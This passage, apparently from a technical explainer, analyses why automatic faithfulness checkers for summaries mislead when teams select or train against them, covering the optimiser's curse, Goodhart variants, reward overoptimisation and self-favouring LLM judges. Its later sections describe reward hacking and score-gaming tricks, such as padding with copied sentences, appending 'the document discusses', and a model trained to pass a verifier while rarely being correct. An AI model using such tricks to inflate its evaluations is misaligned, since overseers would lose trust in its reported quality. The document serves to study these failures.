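The true agreement was probably better than that. The human ranking came from 75 articles per model, all chosen because checkers disagreed about them, and *FaithBench* warns that rankings on such hard cases may not hold in general. At that sample size, a human error rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of almost 6 points, enough to swap neighbouring models by chance. The human ranking also changed depending on which kinds of unsupported content counted as errors. Still, Vectara's LLM judge FaithJudge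 had only 6 inversions against the same labels, helped by the annotated examples in its prompt.

The two checkers can also disagree about well-known models. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a hallucination rate of 6.65 per cent and GPT-4.1 a rate of 11.94. On the HHEM board of October 2026, GPT-4.1 has the lower rate, at 5.6 per cent against 7.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. FaithJudge's ranking uses different documents and includes question answering and descriptions of business data, so the reversal may come from the tasks as well as from the checker. Similarly, no model in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* came first on all four checkers that look facts up in outside sources.

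Two rankings built by the same company place GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in opposite orders, so a developer's choice between them would depend on which ranking they used. Because the articles on the current HHEM leaderboard are private, outsiders cannot read the flagged summaries to find out whether the newer models are less faithful or HHEM penalises their writing style more.

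## Why does choosing the highest score magnify a checker's errors?

A team that picks the highest of many scores is picking partly for faithfulness and partly for whatever else raised the score. Take the score to be the share of a candidate's summaries that the checker passes, so that the score and the true faithfulness rate are both percentages. The score $S$ then splits into three parts:

$$S = T + B + E$$

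$T$ is the true faithfulness rate, $B$ is the checker bias, and $E$ is the sampling error. Scoring more documents reduces only $E$. A high score can come from any of the three, and the score alone does not show which.

A checker's bias affects which model is chosen only if the bias differs between candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that equals true quality plus a constant, which ranks candidates in the same order as true quality.

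### What the winner really gains

Suppose that $T$, $B$ and $E$ vary independently from candidate to candidate and that each follows a normal distribution. Let $w$ be the true rate's share of the total variance:

$$w = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(B)+\text{Var}(E)}$$

Now consider the quantity $T - wS$. Its covariance with $S$ is $\text{Var}(T) - w\,\text{Var}(S)$, which is zero. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so learning a candidate's score changes nothing about the expected value of $T - wS$. Rearranging gives the expected true rate of a candidate with score $s$, where the bars mark averages over all candidates:

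$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S=s] = \bar{T} + w\,(s-\bar{S})$$

The expected true gain is the score gain multiplied by $w$. This also holds for the winner, because the team chose it by score alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the same identity for a normally distributed true value plus independent normal noise.

Take 20 candidates that are 90 per cent faithful on average. Let the standard deviation be 2 points for the true rate, 2 for the bias and 1 for sampling error, which is about right for 900 documents. The variances are 4, 4 and 1, so the scores have a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 5.6 points above average, and its lead breaks down like this:

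| Part of the score | Variance | Points of the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| True faithfulness rate | 4 | 2.5 |
| Checker bias | 4 | 2.5 |
| Sampling error | 1 | 0.6 |

If the bias averages zero, the team reports 95.6 per cent for a model that is really 92.5 per cent faithful. The team was still right to use the checker to choose a model, but would be wrong to believe the 95.6 per cent. A random pick would have gained nothing, and knowing every true rate would have gained 3.7 points, so choosing by the checker's score achieved two thirds of the possible improvement.

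Scoring more documents helps very little. With an unlimited number, sampling error disappears and the winner's lead in score falls to 5.3 points, of which 2.6 are true. The lead in score still exceeds the true lead by about 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 before.

More candidates raise the true gain and the error together:

| Candidates | Lead in score | True lead | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
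| 20 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

This is the sense in which selection magnifies errors. The checker is the same in every row, and its average error over all candidates is zero. But the team releases only the winner, and the more candidates it tries, the larger the error it should expect in the winner's score. (The last row strains the normal model, since a score of 97.5 per cent is close to the ceiling.)

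More of the winner's lead comes from the checker's errors when the candidates are close in quality, as they usually are late in development. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2, the winner of 20 would lead by 4.6 points in score but only 0.8 in true rate. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic for a case like 20 prompts given to one model, because the summaries would resemble each other and the checker would probably misjudge them in similar ways.

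### The optimiser's curse and the reused development set

Decision analysts call the gap between the winner's score and its true value the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best, and its true value is at most as high as that option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero when the estimates are unbiased.

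With three equally good options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten it is too high by 1.54. The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54 standard deviations, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of the 0.22 reported in their original paper a year earlier. The analyst picks the best of those three 73 per cent of the time.

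In the 20-candidate example, the entire 3.1-point gap is an optimiser's curse, because the checker's bias, like sampling error, averages zero across candidates. If the team retested the winner with the same checker on 900 new articles, its expected score would be 95.0 instead of 95.6. The 0.6 points from sampling error would disappear because the articles are a fresh sample, but the 2.5 points of bias would remain because the checker's errors on the model's summaries would follow the same pattern. A team that saw the score hold at 95.0 might conclude that the gain was real, when the model is 92.5 per cent faithful.

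The 0.6-point drop on new articles is a sign of overfitting to the development set, and using fresh documents fixes it. The other 2.5 points come from overfitting to the checker, which can only be detected with a different judge of faithfulness, such as a human reader.

Reusing a development set increases the part of the error that comes from sampling. Each score on the 500 articles has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. If the engineer tried 20 prompt wordings that were equally good and had independent errors, the best would still look 2.5 points better than average. With 100 wordings, it would look 3.4 points better. In practice the overestimate is smaller because a hard article lowers every wording's score at once, and Smith and Winkler point out that positive correlation between estimates reduces how much the best option is overestimated. Gao and colleagues describe this kind of overfitting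 as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the score on a finite sample and the target includes performance on everything else.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the example, the team would multiply the winner's lead by 4/9 and forecast 92.5 per cent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat and likewise recommends Bayesian statistics. However, the 4/9 is hard to find. The team can observe that its scores have a variance of 9 and calculate that sampling accounts for 1, but it needs human labels to learn how the other 8 divides between truth and bias.

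### When the highest scorer is the worse model

So far, choosing by score has always helped on average. It stops helping when a candidate has a large bias and has paid for it in faithfulness. Compare an ordinary model, A, with a model B whose developers have shaped it to please the checker:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True faithfulness rate | 90% | 88% |
| Faithful summaries that the checker passes | 95% | 99% |
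| Unfaithful summaries that the checker passes | 40% | 80% |
| Score | 89.5% | 96.7% |
| Checker bias, in points | −0.5 | +8.7 |

A's score is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, and B's is 0.88 × 0.99 + 0.12 × 0.80 = 0.967. B scores more than 7 points higher even though it writes 20 per cent more unfaithful summaries. The result is worse still for a product that shows readers only the summaries that pass, because about 9.9 per cent of B's passed summaries are unfaithful, compared with about 4.5 per cent of A's.

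A bias of 8.7 points is more than four standard deviations from the mean in the earlier example, so a model like B is very unlikely to appear among 20 ordinary candidates. But if B were added to those 20, whose best score averages 95.6, it would have the highest score about three times in four. When it did, the team would release a model that is 88 per cent faithful instead of one that is about 92.5 per cent faithful.

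El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common such large errors are. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They find that long tails make Goodhart's law more likely to apply. The normal distribution has thin tails, which is why the 20-candidate example looks so benign. A pass rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its errors are limited, but one or two models like B among otherwise ordinary candidates create the same problem.

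### Four ways for the link to weaken

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that people often confuse. The 20-candidate example illustrates the one they call *regressional*. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, so the winner's true value is predictably lower than its score. They consider this unavoidable with any imperfect measure.

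In the *extremal* variant, selection favours cases so unlike the usual ones that the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Suppose a checker has learned from ordinary summaries to treat wording shared with the source as a sign of accuracy. Shared wording is a fair guide until candidates start to build whole summaries by joining source phrases. Mistakes then come from how the phrases are joined, and the checker misses them because the wording still matches the source. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same account of language models in general: strong optimisation moves their outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality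 dominate the score.

*Causal* Goodhart effects come from changing something that accompanies the goal without producing it. Suppose careful summarisers tend to attribute each statement ("the council said"), and the checker gives such sentences higher scores. An engineer who adds "attribute every statement" to the prompt will raise the score without making the model more careful. Wahi reports a real case from outside summarisation, in which an automatic revision of a prompt raised the share of outputs that passed an LLM judge's test of reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at its actual job of finding defects.

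The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own goals. A vendor might tune its model to score well on a leaderboard's checker. A customer who then picks a model from the leaderboard is relying on a score that the vendor has already tuned its model to raise. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the vendor's tuning can work through any of the other mechanisms.

Model B could be an extremal, causal or adversarial case, depending on how it achieved its pass rates. A team that trained B itself has some idea of what to look for, while one that bought it from a vendor has only the 96.7 per cent figure.

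### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Their 2022 experiments are now dated because they used GPT-3 models, and they tested general instruction-following rather than summarisation in particular, but the formulas they found are still the usual starting point.

Measuring true quality at every stage would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They used the large model's preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised answers against a small model while tracking the large model's score. The small model corresponds to the checker, and the large one to the careful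 human reader.

They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of a model's outputs have moved from where they started. The gain $R$ in true quality followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

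The constant $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses, and both can differ between the two methods. Setting the slope to zero shows that true quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Beyond each method's peak, the small model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows slowly with $n$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, true quality would peak at about 150 samples per question, and two thirds of the peak gain would remain at 60,000 samples. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to $n$ = 60,000.

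Averages over many questions hide a lot of variation between individual questions. One question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the small model scored "a sponge" highest, and the large model also rated it well. Out of 100, the small model scored "a tornado" highest, well above the sponge, but the large model gave it a negative score.

Reward models that were larger, or were trained on more comparisons, gave smaller losses. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. However, a larger answering model did not exploit the reward model more. The gap between the two scores was almost the same for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

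Gao and colleagues attribute part of $\alpha$ to the regressional effect, which makes true quality rise more slowly than the score, and most of $\beta$ to the extremal effect. The formula for $w$ shows that the regressional effect with normal noise could never make true quality fall, so the fall is evidence of another effect. The researchers saw no adversarial effects and thought their models were too weak to produce any.

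A limitation of this setup is that the stand-in for human judgement was a reward model from the same family as the reward models it was judging. The researchers warn that reward models may share errors with each other that they do not share with people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods and used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality.

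### Reranking: the top of the checker's ranking decides

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out when best-of-n helps and when it hurts. Imagine every summary that a model might write of one document, ranked by the checker's score, and let $u$ be a summary's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The best of $n$ summaries has the probability density $n u^{n-1}$. For $n$ = 1 this is flat, and as $n$ grows it crowds towards the top. The outcome therefore depends on how true quality changes along the ranking:

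| True quality near the bottom | True quality near the top | Effect of a larger $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with score | Rises with score | True quality keeps rising |
| Rises with score | Falls with score | It rises, then falls |
| Falls with score | Rises with score | It falls, then rises |
| Falls with score | Falls with score | It falls from the start |

Khalaf and colleagues call the second case reward hacking and its turning point the hacking threshold. They state the result for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. If quality at position $u$ were $u - u^{10} + u^{100}$, it would rise at both ends of the ranking, yet the average quality of the chosen summary would rise from 0.42 at $n$ = 1 to 0.55 at $n$ = 4, fall to 0.45 at $n$ = 25, and then rise again. The table holds if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. Even then, the turn can come so early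 that reranking lowers average quality from $n$ = 2 onward.

The result explains why a checker can seem reliable and then fail. Suppose it is wrong only about the 5 per cent of summaries it scores highest. A single summary has a 5 per cent chance of being in that group, the best of 10 has a 40 per cent chance, and the best of 50 has a 92 per cent chance. Khalaf and colleagues tested a similar case by deliberately corrupting the top scores among 60,000 responses to one prompt from TL;DR, a dataset for summarising Reddit posts. When they corrupted the top 5 per cent, a softer selection rule, which sometimes passes over the highest scorer, beat best-of-$n$ by 10 per cent from about $n$ = 50. They had to know the true quality of some responses to tune that rule.

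A related method generates summaries until one passes a threshold, and true quality then levels off instead of falling. If model A does this, 95.5 per cent of the summaries it delivers will be faithful, because that is the faithful share of the summaries the checker passes. More attempts cannot raise this share, since each unfaithful summary still has a 40 per cent chance of passing. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the same ceiling for programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. Weaker models produced more faulty programs that passed, so no number of attempts let them match a sufficiently strong model's first try. When the researchers also counted the harm of delivering faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

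### Training: errors that a model can learn to repeat

In 2026, researchers studied the corresponding question for training, mostly in mathematics and programming. In this kind of training, a *verifier*, such as a set of software tests, checks the model's outputs, and reinforcement learning rewards those that pass.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the simplest theory. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers that pass the checker minus the share of wrong answers that pass. Training makes wrong answers rarer if $J$ is above zero, lets the model drift if $J$ is zero, and makes the model worse if $J$ is below zero. $J$ equals $c - f$, the difference that determines whether a checker with constant error rates ranks models correctly.

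Experiments suggest that random errors in a checker do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupted a programming verifier's verdicts at random. When the rates of false passes and false failures both rose from 5 to 30 per cent, the highest average test result during training fell only from 0.892 to 0.869. These are mostly single runs, so small differences mean little. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined faults in real test suites. Faulty programs that passed did not become more common during training in any of three model families, but in two of the families they did not clearly disappear. The average looked reassuring, but real bugs were concentrated on certain tasks.

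A positive $J$ does not guarantee that training against the checker will improve faithfulness. $J$ is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 for model A and 0.19 for model B, so both are positive, yet a team that trained A into B would have lost two points of faithfulness. The theory assumes that the pass rates stay fixed, but training against a checker can change them, because the model learns to make the kinds of error that pass. A correct answer earns no more reward than an error that always passes.

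*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, states exactly when this causes harm if the verifier passes every correct answer. Correctness falls while the reward rises if wrong answers that pass increase faster than total passes. For instance, if the checker passed every faithful summary, A would score 94.0 and B 97.6. The score rises by 3.6 points from A to B, but passed errors rise by 5.6, so the share of faithful summaries falls by 2 points.

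In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues found that the outcome depended heavily on the share of errors among the answers that passed at the outset. When that share was 10 per cent, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30 per cent, correctness improved at first and then declined, and at 50 per cent it declined throughout.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The researchers designed the task to make cheating easy and had first trained the model on examples of cheating, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about summarisers. The result does show that when a wrong answer is easy to repeat,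 training can produce a model that earns high rewards but is rarely correct.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, finds that the damage from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Errors that a model can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse. Random errors mostly slow learning, and systematic errors that the model cannot trigger cause a gradual or limited loss. The review calls the evidence strong in a narrow range of settings and thin elsewhere. The evidence on factuality checkers is thin, but their errors are seldom random. For example, a checker that scores copied wording too highly does so consistently, and a model can easily learn to copy.

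A team cannot tell by watching the training whether some of the accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, answers and verdicts looks the same either way. Training receives only the verdicts, which would be the same in both cases.

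## How can a summary score well without being more accurate?

Selection and training both favour any writing habit that raises the score, and there are five main ones. Three of them leave false statements in the summary. These are padding it with safe material, making errors of a kind that the checker misses, and writing like the checker's own model. The other two, copying the source and saying less, usually do remove errors, so the true faithfulness rate may rise, but the summary becomes less useful to readers.

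The unfaithful Harwick summary wrongly said that Dana Orr supported the closure of the pool. Its three sentences scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. With invented scores for the new sentences, some possible changes compare like this:

| Version of the summary | Mean score | False statement | Reader learns how Orr voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | Still there | No |
| Add a sentence copied from the source | 0.76 | Still there | No |
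| Delete the last sentence | 0.93 | Gone | No |
| Correct it to "Orr opposed the closure" | 0.93 | Gone | Yes |
| Replace it with "Orr took part in the vote" | 0.94 | Gone | No |

Deleting the false sentence earns as much as correcting it, and replacing it with something vague earns slightly more.

### Adding safe material

The copied sentence in the table scores 0.99. It lifts the mean from 0.68 to 0.76 because the false sentence now counts for a quarter of the score instead of a third. In general, if a summary has $N$ sentences with a mean of $m$, adding $k$ sentences that each score $a$ gives

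$$\text{new mean} = \frac{N m + k a}{N + k}$$

Adding three copied sentences would raise the Harwick summary's score to 0.84, and adding eight would raise it above 0.90. The lowest sentence score would stay at 0.20 in both cases.

Padding helps unfaithful summaries most. The corrected Harwick summary would gain less than 0.02 from the same copied sentence. If both versions included it, the gap between them would shrink from 0.24 to 0.18, so padding also makes it harder to tell good candidates from bad ones.

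In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025), Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether meaningless additions to summaries raise the scores of real checkers. They used QuestEval, the version of SummaC with a trained layer, three trained scorers (AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval) and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. To find a promising phrase, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top fifth of summaries as scored by each checker. These pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", so they added "the document discusses" to the end of other summaries. In a separate test, they added a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document.

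These additions raised the scores from SummaC and the three trained scorers by about 0.1 to 0.15, roughly as much as correcting real errors did. The increase was often larger than the score difference between summaries by big models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller models such as Mistral-7B. The scores from GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. The researchers did not class QuestEval as easy to game, but real corrections hardly changed its scores either.

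Some hand-picked examples from the paper make it possible to see how much of the effect comes from averaging. Each begins with a single-sentence summary:

| Checker | Summary alone | Added phrase alone | Average of the two | Summary plus phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

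For UniEval and MiniCheck, the final score is exactly what averaging would give. SummaC and AlignScore gave higher scores than averaging would, so the phrase must also have changed how they scored the rest of the text. With a pass mark of 0.5, three of these four summaries would have gone from failing to passing.

Ramprasad and Wallace also compared the effects of real corrections and harmless edits on scores. They took summaries with known errors, each paired with a version in which a person had fixed the error and changed as little else as possible. GPT-4 then edited the faulty summaries in ways that should not affect accuracy, such as paraphrasing them, reordering their sentences or inserting an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good checker's score would rise for the correction and stay the same for the other edits. Only GPT-4o-mini met this standard consistently. Scores from SummaC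 and the trained scorers rose sharply when the irrelevant source sentence was added, often by at least as much as for the correction, although the error was still there. MiniCheck and UniEval scores also fell when GPT-4 used "not" to rephrase a statement without changing its meaning.

GPT-4 may have introduced errors of its own, though the researchers believe these were rare. Such errors could explain some of the lower scores, but not why adding an irrelevant sentence raised scores.

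A summariser that habitually begins "The document discusses" may have an advantage over one that goes straight to the point. The phrase came from summaries that already scored highly, so some summarisers do write this way. Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment does not show how big the advantage would be in ordinary text. One could object that nobody would release a summariser that ends every summary with "the document discusses", and that a checker cannot be expected to cope with such strange text. Ramprasad and Wallace reasonably reply that people present these checkers as suitable for any document and any summary, so it is unclear which inputs would count as unfair.

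Padding can raise a summary's score even when the metric checks each claim separately. "Harwick has a council" and "the council has councillors" are both supported, and a metric that reports the fraction of supported claims gives each the same weight as the claim about Orr. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on short biographies, a different task from summarisation, using FActScore to check them against Wikipedia. Biographies by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 54.0 per cent. The same model scored 83.0 per cent after training on examples full of obvious facts, and 78.0 per cent after training on repetitive examples. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2 per cent by stating obvious facts.

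When the researchers filtered out obvious and repeated claims, the score fell from 83.0 to 36.2, while the ordinary biographies lost only about 4 points. They also falsified about half of the supported claims in the model's biographies, and with enough filler, these biographies outscored the originals.

The gains were much smaller where ordinary answers already scored well. On medical questions, for example, adding obvious facts raised Mistral's score only from 83.4 to 83.6 per cent. This follows from the averaging formula, since filler barely raises the score of a text that already scores nearly as well as the filler. Padding should therefore add little to the average score of a strong modern summariser. It matters more when a team counts the summaries above a threshold, because the ones that padding lifts above the threshold are the bad ones.

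The same problem occurs with long documents. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) used a common method that applies the SummaC formula to the source passages most similar to each summary sentence. A copied sentence will normally be matched with its original and score close to the maximum. When the researchers made harmless edits to summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers, the scores from all six checkers changed to some extent. A larger version of MiniCheck than the one Ramprasad and Wallace used was the steadiest, though it still had trouble with negation.

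### Errors of a kind that the checker misses

Suppose a summary of the Harwick report contains the sentence "Councillor Dana Orr voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool for repairs." Nearly every word comes from the source, but Orr voted against the closure. A checker that relies on shared wording could easily accept this sentence, even if it would catch a wrong price. Godbole and Jia found that recent checkers still miss many such errors.

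A factuality checker that catches some kinds of error more often than others favours models whose errors it tends to miss. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of summaries with a wrong figure but only 20 per cent of those that confuse who did what. Two models each produce unfaithful summaries 10 per cent of the time, the first by getting figures wrong and the second by confusing who did what. Ignoring false alarms, the checker flags 8 per cent of the first model's summaries and 2 per cent of the second's, although the models are equally faithful. The second model would score better than the first until 40 per cent of its summaries were unfaithful.

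Ramprasad and Wallace tested how much checkers depend on surface features by training a small neural network to predict human verdicts from those features alone. The features included the overlap in word pairs and names between summary and source, and how much shorter the summary was. A case counted as easy if the network was confident and right, and hard if it was confident and wrong. All six checkers did best on the easy cases and struggled on the hard ones. Performance dropped most sharply for QuestEval and SummaC, and less for MiniCheck, UniEval and GPT-4o-mini.

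Hard cases are by definition those in which the surface features suggest the wrong label, so a checker that relies on those features should do badly on them. Some of the drop may instead come from errors in the human labels. If a label is wrong, the network's correct prediction will look like a confident mistake, so the case will count as hard and even a perfect checker will seem to fail on it.

LLM judges may also accept an unsupported claim because it matches their training data. Suppose an article reports that a company has moved its headquarters from London to Dublin, and the summary says that the company is based in London. A judge trained on data from before the move may accept the summary. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini on facts from Wikipedia and on altered versions of those facts, each with a document that supported it. The judge scored an unsupported claim above a supported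 one in 0.2 per cent of cases when the document agreed with the real world, and in 3.1 per cent when the document contradicted the real world and the unsupported claim was true.

The error is still rare, and the researchers built the test to provoke it. But news often reports that something has changed, so a news publisher would encounter such cases more often than most users.

### Writing like the checker's own model

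To table a motion means to put it forward for discussion in Britain, but to postpone it in the United States. If the Harwick report said that the council had tabled a motion, a model trained mostly on American text might write that the council had postponed it. A judge built on the same model would probably make the same mistake and pass the summary.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that every checker that sees only the source and the summary has a problem of this sort. (The same researchers wrote the study of ROUGE and small gaps between models.) Such a checker $M$ gives a score to any summary $y$ of a source $x$. It therefore defines a summariser of its own, one that always produces the highest-scoring text:

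$$g(x) = \arg\max_{y}\ M(x, y)$$

The checker never scores a summary higher than $g(x)$, the output of its own summariser $g$, even when the summary is better. Its scores are therefore misleading for any summariser better than $g$.

A clear example comes from translation. A German sentence says that a man is not ill but has a bad hangover, using the word "Kater", which can also mean a tomcat. Prism-src, a translation checker built on a translation model, gives the correct human translation a score of −1.6. It gives a better score, −0.4, to a version in which the man has a powerful cat. That version came from a search for the translation to which Prism-src's own model assigns the highest probability.

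One experiment used a search to build summaries with high QuestEval scores. The search started with an empty summary and repeatedly added whichever source sentence raised the score most, until the summary reached a set length. On two collections of news summaries, the results had higher QuestEval scores than any of the summarisers in the collection (16 in one, 25 in the other). On the larger collection, they were among the worst by ROUGE-2, which compares a summary with one written by a person. The human-written summaries had lower QuestEval scores than nearly all the models' summaries.

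The researchers then compared every summariser's output with the summaries their search had found. More similar outputs had higher QuestEval scores, with an average correlation of 0.88. They suspect that QuestEval gives higher scores to machine-written text because part of it was trained on the same news dataset as the summarisers.

This evidence is more about overall quality than faithfulness. QuestEval also measures coverage, and ROUGE does not check accuracy. Nobody read the summaries the search produced, but they consisted of copied sentences and were probably mostly faithful. Deutsch and colleagues accept that faithfulness has to be checked against the source. They recommend using metrics that do this to diagnose how a model behaves, and advise against maximising their scores.

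Not all current checkers share QuestEval's bias against human writing. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared human summaries with those of five recent LLMs. People who did not know who had written each summary preferred the human ones in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons and rated them as more faithful on average. When the researchers checked claims against the source alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average on only one of five datasets, a set of science articles where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms.

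For LLM judges, the equivalent worry is that they favour their own family of models. A judge that gives its own summaries high marks may simply be right about them, so researchers need some independent measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings of 5,364 texts by nine LLMs, about a third of them news summaries. They fitted a model that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

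$$\text{judge's score} = \delta + \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma\,[\text{own text}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}]$$

Here $\delta$ is the judge's general leniency and $\beta$ measures how closely its scores follow human opinion. The bonus $\gamma$ applies only to the judge's own texts, and $\lambda$ only to texts by other models in its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave their own texts a bonus of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about as large as the difference between those two models' scores. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

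For most models, the bias was smaller on summaries than on open-ended questions, and it was not always in the expected direction. Llama 3 8B rated its own output lower than human raters did, especially on faithfulness. The researchers also warn that some models may have been trained on the older summarisation datasets, which could have hidden part of the bias.

In more recent work on other tasks, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026, *Who Judges Matters*) had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers to general prompts. Each judge saw answers from a larger or smaller model in its family, never its own. Every family still received more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Answers from the judge's family were easier for it to predict, with each token about twice as probable on average. Allowing for this predictability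 reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. This suggests, but does not prove, that judges rate writing as better partly because it is familiar.

Hiding the models' names does little to stop a judge from favouring its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8 per cent of this bias. A publisher that uses a GPT judge to choose between a GPT model and a Claude model therefore can't rely on a narrow GPT win, even if the names are hidden.

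### Copying the source

The safest way to summarise the Harwick report is to copy its sentences. A summary that consists of "The work will take six months and cost £400,000" is faithful and would score about 0.99. Unlike padding, copying does avoid errors. But a higher score might mean either that a candidate model has become better at paraphrasing or that it has stopped paraphrasing.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to tell whether a model is more accurate or just copies more. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source. They then sorted the training examples into four groups by coverage and trained a separate copy of BART on each, with no special training in accuracy. Human annotators rated 200 summaries from each model. On Gigaword, a dataset for writing headlines from the first sentences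 of news stories, the model that copied least had a coverage of 50.3 per cent, and annotators judged 71.8 per cent of its output faithful. The model that copied most had a coverage of 86.9 per cent, and annotators judged 89.2 per cent of its output faithful.

These four points form a curve that shows how much faithfulness a developer can get simply by copying more. Ladhak and colleagues call a model's distance above or below the curve its effective faithfulness. The table compares four other models with the curve on Gigaword, using straight lines between the points:

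| Model | Coverage | Rated faithful | Curve at that coverage | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training filtered by DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation skips training examples that the model predicts very poorly, and the DAE method ignores words that the DAE checker marks as unsupported. Both beat ordinary BART by 3 to 4 points, but neither beat the curve, so a developer could have done as well by training BART on examples that copy more.

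The paper goes further and attributes most of the improvement to extra copying, but the Gigaword figures do not quite support this. Moving along the curve from ordinary BART's coverage to Loss Truncation's accounts for only about 0.6 points of Loss Truncation's 3.8-point gain. The rest brought the model up to the curve from well below it.

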